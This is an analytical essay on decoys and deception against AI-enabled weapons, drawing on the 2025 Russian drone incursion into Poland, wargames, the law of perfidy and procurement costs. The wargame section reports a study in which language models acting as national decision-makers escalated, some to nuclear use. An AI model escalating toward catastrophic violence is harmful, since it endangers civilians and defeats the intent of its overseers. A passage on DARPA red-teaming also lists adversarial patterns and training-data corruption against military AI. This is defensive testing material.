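Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argues that AI may help those who hide weapons more than those who look for them. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book, explains one of his two reasons. Sensor data may be false, so analysts need a rule for which data to ignore, but they can't derive that rule from the same data.

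The other reason is computational. Extra sensors rule out some wrong interpretations of the battlefield, but the work of combining their data can grow faster than the available computing power. If a satellite sees 20 identical lorries on one pass and 20 on the next, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match them up. Good software can match two passes without trying them all, but no known method is quick in every case for three or more.

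Lin points out that this difficulty applies to the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Tracking a few dozen launchers on a limited road network could be one of the easier cases. The argument about false data therefore seems to support Geist's conclusion better than the argument about the limits of computers.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, imagine a "fog of war machine", an automated planner that would combine decoys, fake radio traffic and careful placement of real equipment. It could train two programs against each other, one making fakes and the other trying to spot them. The hider would have complete data on its own forces, while the searcher would have only incomplete and possibly false observations. The article is a forecast and reports no trial of such a machine.

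Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, think technology is helping the searcher. Part of their argument is that missiles have become more accurate. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 study, puts the chance that one submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and 90% by 2017. Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) gives a rise from 79% to 96% for two warheads from a land-based Minuteman III. On the Minuteman figures, the chance of destroying all of 20 silos rises from under 1% to 44%, if each silo's fate is independent. Hardened silos therefore protect missiles less than they used to, which makes hiding the missiles more important.

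Lieber and Press argue that hiding is becoming harder too. Drones can watch a site continuously, radar satellites can track moving vehicles, and ground sensors can identify vehicles from their sound and vibration. A state can also study a rival's routes and communications for years in peacetime, as the United States did with Soviet submarines.

Press also responds to sceptics who point to early algorithms to argue that AI is easy to deceive. He thinks machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve with more data and faster processors. Like retraining on captured decoys, this requires correctly labelled data. But a dummy can corrupt years of data only if it goes undetected the whole time, and each new kind of sensor adds another way to detect it.

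Iran's experience in 2026 offers some support for the hiders, though tunnels probably did more than decoys to save its launchers.

pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post, accepts that a country can build decoys fairly quickly but argues that an attacker with better AI could respond to each countermeasure sooner. If so, the outcome depends on how fast each side adapts, as with drone software in Ukraine.

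Stability also depends on what each side believes. Press warns that submarines can become vulnerable without their owner noticing. Decoys can also stop working unnoticed, because an enemy that has learned to recognise them has good reason to keep quiet. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, though he says it is too early to test this empirically. A country might therefore feel safe enough to wait during an alarm if it trusts its decoys, but let software speed up its response if it doubts them.

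Geist and Blumenthal expect deception to create a "more jittery world", because even countries that wanted to build trust couldn't be sure what the other side was hiding.

### How a false target could start or widen a war

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Nobody had tried to deceive the system, but a decoy could cause a similar false alarm.

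An alarm should be more convincing when an attack is already more likely. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm has a 9% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real.

If decoys then raise the rate of false alarms to one day in 100, the chance that an alarm is real drops to 50%. Operators who know about the decoys will be more cautious, and may even ignore a real attack. Software still set to the old rate will treat every alarm as 91% likely to be real.

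An automated defence might also fire at a decoy before anyone can correct it. If its shots land across a border, the other side may see them as an attack and respond. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises similar fears of "flash wars" between fast autonomous weapons. Automated systems can make deadly mistakes even without deception. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing their crews. These were friendly forces with no reason to retaliate, but a rival might retaliate after a similar mistake.

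Uncertainty about damage gives an attacker a reason to keep striking. Suppose an attacker wants to be at least 95% sure of having destroyed each of 10 launchers, and each strike works 80% of the time. If it can check the results, it repeats only the failed strikes and needs 12.5 strikes on average to destroy them all. If it can't, it has to strike each launcher twice, which takes 20 strikes, or 80 if there are also 30 decoys it can't tell from launchers. Each additional strike could kill civilians or provoke retaliation. But decoys can also lead an attacker to stop early, if it mistakes destroyed decoys for real launchers.

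### Drones over Poland

Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during an attack on Ukraine. Polish authorities first counted 19 airspace violations and later 21. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that prosecutors eventually found that more than 30 drones had come down in 27 places, and identifies the drones as Gerberas.

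Most of the Russian drones that entered Poland were unarmed, but the exact number isn't public. Many of the first 16 investigators recovered were foam-and-wood decoys, according to The Irish Times (*Poland will not be intimidated by Russian ‘provocation’, says president*, 2025). Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, then said that the drones had carried no ammunition (The Irish Times, *Russian drone incursion into Poland ‘was Kremlin test on Nato reaction’*, 2025). But in November, General Maciej Klisz said that several had carried explosives (UNITED24 Media, *Absolutely Real Threat*, 2025). Prosecutors found most of the drones unarmed but haven't disclosed what the ones NATO shot down were carrying, so their findings are compatible with Klisz's account.

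Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off to intercept the drones, supported by an Italian early-warning aircraft. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that they shot down at least three, and Newsday (2025) reports at most four. PRIO's *Moscow downplays drone incursion on Poland* reports that Poland classed only four as a threat. If so, the defenders didn't fire at every drone they saw, and most of the decoys drew no missiles.

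The response was still expensive. At least three missiles hit the ground, striking a house, a field and a forest. The US military pays roughly $500,000 for an AIM-9X, about half the CSIS figure used earlier. At that price, those three missiles alone would have cost about 17 times as much as thirty Gerberas at $3,000 each.

The house was in the village of Wyryki-Wola, and its owner was downstairs when the roof was destroyed. Prosecutors found that an AIM-9X missile from a Dutch F-35 had hit the house, not a drone as first reported, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026). They concluded that the pilot had acted lawfully but haven't said publicly whether the missile missed its target or malfunctioned.

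The retired Polish general Roman Polko told the newspaper that fighter jets and their missiles aren't designed for shooting down drones, but he also pointed out that a drone left alone might have hit a block of flats. The earlier firing rule can include both risks. The defender should fire when

p × k × L > interceptor price + expected damage from the interceptor

Firing a $500,000 missile that works 80% of the time to prevent a possible $10 million loss is worth the cost only if the chance that the drone is armed is above about 6%. If the missile also has a 10% chance of hitting a building and doing $5 million of damage, the threshold doubles to 12.5%.

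Governments reacted strongly but did not attack Russia. Polish authorities called the incursion an "act of aggression", according to Michigan Public (2025). Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but that he saw no reason to believe it was on the brink of war (Newswav's *What are Gerbera drones?*). Poland requested consultations with its NATO allies, and the UN Security Council met. NATO deployed a new mission, Eastern Sentry, from 13 September, according to h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026).

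That same day, Poland scrambled jets again, closed an airport and put its air defences on the highest alert because of drones over Ukraine. Tusk called these measures "preventive", according to Fortune's *Poland scrambles jets, shuts key airport amid drone threat* (2025). The earlier incursion had probably made Poland less willing to wait before acting.

Whether Russia meant to send the drones into Poland remains disputed. Sikorski called the incursion a test of NATO's reactions. Rzeczpospolita's sources say investigators lean towards a similar explanation, that Russia wanted to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. The official reasoning is secret, and prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 because they couldn't establish who had ordered the attack. Some drones contained Polish SIM cards, which might suggest planning but don't show where Russia intended the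 drones to go.

The incident shows that mostly unarmed drones can make governments raise their level of alert and that a defender's own weapon can do the damage. But the drones didn't cause a rapid exchange of attacks. The incursion lasted about seven hours, no one died, and pilots and commanders had time to decide which drones to engage. An automated defence programmed to destroy every intruder might have fired many more missiles over Polish villages. However, *Russia's drone incursions* (2025), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), warned that a weaker response would embolden Russia.

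### What wargames have tested

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players represented countries including the United States, China and Japan, and commanded autonomous forces whose degree of independence they could choose. The speed of these forces led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This makes it more plausible that fast autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, but one exploratory game can't show how often that would happen. The study recommends further games and research on how new weapons could cause escalation.

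Another RAND project adapted a commercial tabletop game to represent a battle between American and Russian companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes one experiment with remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles and another with vehicles whose AI improved their picture of the battlefield. Games at this level can show how units fight, but not whether a government would widen the war.

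Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study that found more nuclear use in wargames with heavy computer automation. Those games may also have differed in other ways, and a computer that calculates the results of a battle is not an autonomous weapon. In HAI's own simulation, five language models made military and diplomatic decisions for countries. All five escalated in some runs, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

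A War on the Rocks article questions whether such results reveal a model's general tendencies. It responds to an experiment by a researcher named Payne with three new cases, run without set goals or a fixed menu of moves. It suggests that the goals set in a game may explain the escalation, but admits that a few runs can't settle the question.

None of these games isolates the effect of decoys. Ullah and colleagues' simulation with drones disguised as birds varied deception, but measured only which drones the software pursued and destroyed. A useful experiment would give several groups the same crisis and real attack, then vary the number of decoys, whether the players know about them and whether a person has to approve each shot. It would also need many repetitions, because one aggressive player can determine a game's outcome.

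### Lawful tricks and perfidy

The law of war permits military deception with a few narrow exceptions, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), which discusses machines deceiving other machines.

The most relevant exception is perfidy. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing enemies by deceiving them into trusting that the law protects someone, for example by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The same article allows ruses, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

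A crew that attacks a wooden decoy Patriot has mistaken it for a real one. Armed men who hide in an ambulance instead exploit soldiers' obedience to the law that protects ambulances. If they jump out and open fire, other soldiers will be less willing to spare real ambulances.

Disguising a drone as a bird is lawful because the law of war doesn't give birds protected status. Disguising an attack boat as a fishing boat to get close to a ship and kill its crew is perfidy. Disguising a launcher as a civilian lorry only to avoid attack isn't perfidy under the Protocol, as long as the crew drops the disguise before firing, but it puts real lorries at greater risk. Marking a launcher with a red cross is illegal even if no one is hurt.

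The rule is harder to apply when a disguise deceives only software. Suppose a printed pattern makes a drone's software classify an armed vehicle as an ambulance, though a person would see the weapon. The case for calling this perfidy seems strong if commanders programmed the drone to spare ambulances because the law requires it, and the vehicle's crew uses that protection to get close and kill. The pattern then exploits the commanders' compliance with the law. One could still argue that the disguise is a ruse, because software cannot trust and so cannot be betrayed.

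### Civilian harm from deceived weapons

A lawful decoy can still endanger civilians. A dummy launcher beside a block of flats, for example, would draw fire towards the residents. The Protocol requires defenders to avoid placing military targets near civilians as far as feasible, and the same caution makes sense for decoys. British decoy sites in open farmland drew bombs away from cities.

Attackers have to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Whether they met these duties depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a strike on a convincing dummy could be lawful even if it kills civilians and its only military result is a destroyed decoy. If an autonomous weapon makes the final choice of target, its operators have to do much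 of the checking before launch, when they may not know who will be near the target.

Efforts to overcome deception can also endanger civilians. Suppose a drone's software recognises 90% of real launchers and mistakes 0.5% of civilian lorries for launchers. If it examined each of 500 lorries in an area once, it would misidentify 2.5 on average. The enemy then covers its launchers with nets that lower the software's average score for them by one standard deviation. Under the bell-curve model from missile defence, the operators can restore the 90% recognition rate by lowering the threshold, but the software would then mistake about 29 lorries for launchers.

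## Procurement: what armed forces buy and how they test it

Armed forces know more about decoys than they publish, but their spending gives some hints about what they believe. These hints are imperfect because part of any defence budget is secret and old programmes can keep their funding out of habit.

American forces have received more than 25,000 AN/ALE-50 decoys, according to Knight. An aircraft tows the decoy behind it to draw away missiles already in flight. American forces have bought far fewer decoys that imitate whole aircraft, and they seem to have bought even fewer ground decoys.

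### The price of a MALD

In 2018 Raytheon received $96.1 million to build 250 MALD-Js, the jamming version of the American air-launched decoy, according to the trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. That is about $384,000 each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Continuing the Jam* reports an earlier contract for 202, which comes to $404,000 each, including containers. The Air Force had planned to buy 3,000 MALDs of both versions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Raytheon delivered the 2,000th in 2018.

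One MALD-J costs as much as 128 Gerberas at $3,000 each, or nearly 15,000 of the Ukrainian volunteers' $26 dummies. It can still be worth buying, because if an aircraft and its crew are worth $100 million, a MALD-J pays for itself by cutting the chance of losing them by 0.4 percentage points.

Decoys compare less favorably with armed missiles. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026) requests $355 million for 1,000 missiles from a new cheap family, FAMM. That is $355,000 each, slightly less than a MALD-J cost in 2018. Defenders have to shoot at these missiles too, and any they miss will explode. But the FAMM price is a forecast, because the first deliveries are due in 2027, according to *DoW disclose conditions for FAMM missile production next year* (Hill, 2026). A MALD-J can also jam radars and imitate a particular aircraft, which an ordinary cruise missile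 isn't designed to do.

The Air Force's missile budget has no line for MALD in 2025, 2026 or 2027. The service may think it has enough of them, or it may doubt that they still fool modern radars. It could also be buying something newer in secret, since the 2027 request includes $623 million for classified missile programmes. It still supports its existing decoys under a five-year contract from September 2025 worth up to $85.2 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The Navy awarded a $112.3 million contract in December 2019 to develop its own version (I-Connect007's *U.S. Navy Awards Raytheon $112 Million Miniature Air-Launched Decoy Contract* (2019)).

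Raytheon expects demand for its MALD decoy to return. Its promotional piece *A new day dawns for the MALD® decoy* (2026) announces preparations to restart production, possibly with a second line in Europe, and says that the current model meets requirements NATO recently set for an air-launched decoy. Even by the company's own estimate, deliveries could take up to two years to begin after a contract, about as long as Russia took to go from planning its decoy drones to producing them.

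Britain has chosen a reusable drone for a similar job. The government announced StormShroud in May 2025 with an initial investment of £19 million. The small drone flies ahead of fighter aircraft, and its jammer can fill a radar screen with false aircraft. It has to transmit to do this, which could reveal its position.

### Why American Patriot batteries lack decoys

US Patriot units mostly try to survive by moving between alternate positions, and don't use decoys the way Ukrainian units do. In their Modern War Institute article, Alexander and Burlison attribute this to a lack of equipment and training. A battery's official equipment list includes no decoys or materials for building them, and soldiers don't train with decoys because the Army's manual of air-defence techniques has only one sentence on them.

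A commander who wanted to build a dummy launcher would need approval from at least two levels up, which for a battery is normally the brigade. But American air-defence brigades usually support the commander of the whole joint force directly, so in practice the request goes to the commander of a division or corps. Strategic deception plans need approval at the same level. In Ukraine, brigades and even single batteries run their own decoys.

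Alexander and Burlison want the Army's regional commands to let battalion and battery commanders use medium-fidelity decoys on their own authority. They also want the Army to supply battalions with building materials, including broken equipment, and to include decoys in its training and manuals. None of this requires new technology. The Army intended its portable Bradley dummy to use hardware-store materials and to need only one infantry squad to carry it and set it up.

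High-level approval can help prevent a dummy battery from drawing missiles onto a neighbouring unit or contradicting a larger deception plan. The Ukrainian decoy maker quoted earlier also warned that dummies scattered without a plan can lead the enemy to the real equipment. A reasonable compromise would be to give battery commanders standing permission to place dummies within agreed areas, away from homes and other units, and require them only to report the locations.

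Units may not use the decoys they are given. In the late 1980s, an officer who studied the US military's inflatable decoys for tanks and other fighting vehicles found that most units left them sealed in the supply room, because someone had signed for them and would have to account for any damage. Walker Mills, a Marine captain, retells this in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. Treating decoys as ammunition, which units expect to use up, would remove that worry.

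### Radio decoys and deceptive drones

Mills's argument dates from around 2019 but fits the later full-scale war in Ukraine well. Russian and Chinese forces find small units by their radio signals. A decoy that imitates a radio needs to do much less than a real one, so it should cost a fraction as much. Mills imagines a rugged, disposable, pocket-sized emitter that a patrol could leave behind or a drone could drop. Often a decoy only has to confuse part of the enemy's intelligence system briefly, so he sees MALD as part of a bias towards the "exquisite and expensive".

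He offers little evidence that this works. He mentions American wargames in which false command-post signals were particularly effective at confusing enemy fire, but gives no figures. In a Pacific exercise described in Small Wars Journal, a brigade set up a task force to imitate its own command post with physical decoys and emitters. An officer from the brigade said the false post attracted attention, but one exercise isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

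The economic case for cheap emitters is stronger. According to the U.S. Army's article on deception, a unit has to set aside real radios and a terminal from the network that tracks friendly forces to make a false command post transmit convincingly. A cheap emitter would free this equipment for the real command post.

One decoy emitter won an Army contest in 2023, but by September 2024 it had only passed laboratory tests and still needed a manufacturer, according to Knight. The Army tested MAGPIE, the device that rebroadcasts a unit's signals, in early 2024. The 101st Airborne Division has since introduced a decoy emitter for its soldiers (AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*). For 2025 the Army also asked for $9.3 million to develop a system that shows units how they look to an enemy listening for radio signals. Imitating a command post is hard without this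 information. The Air Force's 2027 request for a single type of cruise missile, the JASSM, is more than 200 times that $9.3 million.

The Army's plans became more ambitious in October 2026. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive Its Enemies* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. The same month, the Army published guidance titled *How the Army Fights* (2026). *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026) summarises this guidance as disrupting the enemy's command, striking its forces, assaulting them and surviving their response. The guidance's foreword warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave commanders less time to decide; deception could restore some of that time.

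The Army is also setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command to put autonomous equipment into at least six types of formation, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Uncrewed vehicles are well suited to use as decoys because they can move and transmit without risking a crew. The Army had already been studying robots that imitate tanks or infantry squads.

Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices, according to Ryan and Singer. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere.

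CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* calls for new "ghost armies", units devoted to deception. These specialists would probably build better false command posts, but a Patriot battery under attack can't wait for them to arrive, so it would still need to be able to use decoys itself.

### What to require of an AI weapon

An army that buys autonomous weapons has to consider the enemy's decoys as well as its own. Its acceptance tests should include decoys that the software has never encountered. Maurin suggests that a false signature might work the first time, which is plausible but untested. The weapon's maker shouldn't build these decoys or see them before the test, because it could then train the software on them.

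The formula used earlier for the toy-car experiment also gives the number of decoys such a test needs. If the software rejects all 59 decoys in a test, the buyer can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 5% of decoys of that general kind. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 decoys. The decoys have to be different designs, because copies would tend to give the same result. At $5,000 each, 59 decoys would cost $295,000, less than one FAMM missile. The software should also have to recognise real targets in the same test, because otherwise software that rejects everything would pass.

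The contract should specify a false-alarm rate per flight as well as per object. In the model by Kish and colleagues, a munition that mistook 2.5% of false targets for real ones still attacked a false target in 32% of flights. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 2.5% rate and leave the buyer unprepared for how often flights would include an attack on a false target.

A second kind of sensor can reduce these errors. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each recognise 95% of real launchers but mistake 30% of decoys for launchers, and the weapon attacks only when both detect a launcher. If their errors are independent, the weapon recognises 90% of launchers and accepts 9% of decoys. If the enemy puts a heater in every decoy that fools the camera, the errors are no longer independent, and the weapon could again accept 30% of decoys while still missing 10% of real launchers. Test decoys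 therefore need to imitate a launcher's heat as well as its appearance.

The contract should also cover software updates. In the earlier retraining example, responding to new decoys in one week instead of three cut the cost multiplier from 3.3 to 2.0. An army can't respond that quickly if only the manufacturer may change the software, or if the weapons sit in sealed containers that take months to reach. Each update also needs a quick retest, because fixing one weakness can create another, as happened partway through ARMOR's training.

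Finally, the army needs enough weapons to be able to waste some on decoys. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth" of American munitions stocks. *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a weapon against ballistic missiles that costs less than $750,000 a shot. Under the earlier firing rule, with $10 million of damage at stake and an 80% chance of success, such an interceptor is worth firing at an object that has at least about a 9% chance of being a real warhead. The threshold for a $3 million Patriot missile is 38%.

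### Official tests of deceived AI

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required developers to show that their weapons work against adaptive enemies who use realistic countermeasures. A plywood decoy of a launcher would count, but the directive set no maximum error rate and no minimum number of decoys, so two programmes could meet it with very different tests.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has run two programmes on this problem. GARD developed defences against inputs designed to mislead AI, and software for testing those defences. In 2024 DARPA was handing GARD's tools over to the Pentagon's AI office. SABER, which followed, sets up a "red team" to attack the military's own AI as an enemy would. It focuses on autonomous air and ground systems expected to reach the battlefield within one to three years. DARPA's public description of SABER gives its aims and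 methods but no results.

The attacks that DARPA lists for SABER include adversarial patterns, corrupted training data and stealing a copy of the model. All are worth testing, but none replaces a test with ordinary dummies, which are the cheapest attack and which an enemy can build without knowing anything about the software. A red team that spends all its time on sophisticated attacks could overlook dummies.

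Ordinary equipment trials may have a narrower focus. In October 2026 the US government scheduled a demonstration of uncrewed ground vehicles called GroundBreaker 1. According to one competitor's press release in Soldier Systems Daily, the evaluators would look at technological maturity, operational readiness and how well the vehicles work with other systems. The release doesn't list resistance to deception, though the government's full criteria may be longer. Such resistance also matters less for a vehicle that carries supplies than for one that chooses targets.

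### One costly missile or many cheap ones

A small, cheap drone can't carry enough explosive to destroy a bunker or enough fuel to cross an ocean, and a good heat sensor or radar can cost more than the rest of the drone. An expensive weapon may also be the only one that gets past the defences. In these cases, being better at telling targets from decoys can justify a higher price, and the cost-per-kill formula shows how much higher.

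The Air Force's 2027 request includes 821 JASSMs for $2.18 billion, or $2.66 million each, about 7.5 times the price of a FAMM. The budget does not report how well either missile distinguishes launchers from decoys, so the error rates here are assumptions. Suppose there are 10 real launchers and each missile recognises 90% of them, but the JASSM mistakes 9% of decoys for launchers and the FAMM mistakes 90%.

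| Missile | Chance that a shot at a real launcher destroys it | Cost per real kill, no decoys | 30 decoys | 300 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM | 80% | $3.3 million | $4.3 million | $13.3 million |
| FAMM | 80% | $0.4 million | $1.8 million | $13.8 million |
| FAMM | 30% | $1.2 million | $4.7 million | $36.7 million |

If both missiles are equally lethal, the cheap one is the better buy until the defender has about 257 decoys for its 10 launchers, which few defenders could manage. Its advantage shrinks quickly if it has a smaller warhead or if defenders shoot down more of the cheap missiles. With 30 decoys, the expensive missile becomes the better buy once the cheap one's chance of destroying a launcher falls below about 33%.

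A missile that is better at telling decoys from targets can also be too expensive to be worth buying, however many decoys the enemy uses. The LRASM, an anti-ship relative of the JASSM with extra sensors for finding a particular ship, costs $4.9 million in the same budget, almost 14 times as much as a FAMM. Some of the difference may come from the smaller order of 156 missiles. Even if the LRASM mistook only a tenth as many decoys for targets, it would still waste more money on them than the FAMM.

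Delivery costs can change which missile is cheaper per kill. With 30 decoys, attacking everything that looks real takes 36 FAMMs on average but fewer than 12 JASSMs. If carrying each missile to its launch point costs more than about $750,000, the JASSM becomes cheaper per kill even if the two are equally lethal. A $100 million aircraft that carries two missiles and has a 1.5% chance of being shot down adds an expected $750,000 to the cost of each missile. A cheap missile with a short range raises that risk because the aircraft must fly closer to the target.

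Weapons need to distinguish real targets from false ones for legal as well as financial reasons. A missile that accepts 90% of plywood launchers as targets may also accept too many civilian lorries to be lawful to use near a road, whatever it costs.

The sensor and the warhead don't have to be in the same machine. If a reconnaissance drone could tell launchers from decoys as accurately as the JASSM does in this example, it would save about 24 FAMMs, worth $8.6 million, in one attack. One good sensor could find targets for many cheap missiles and might survive to be used again. But it would have to send the launchers' positions before the launchers moved, and the enemy could try to jam the link.
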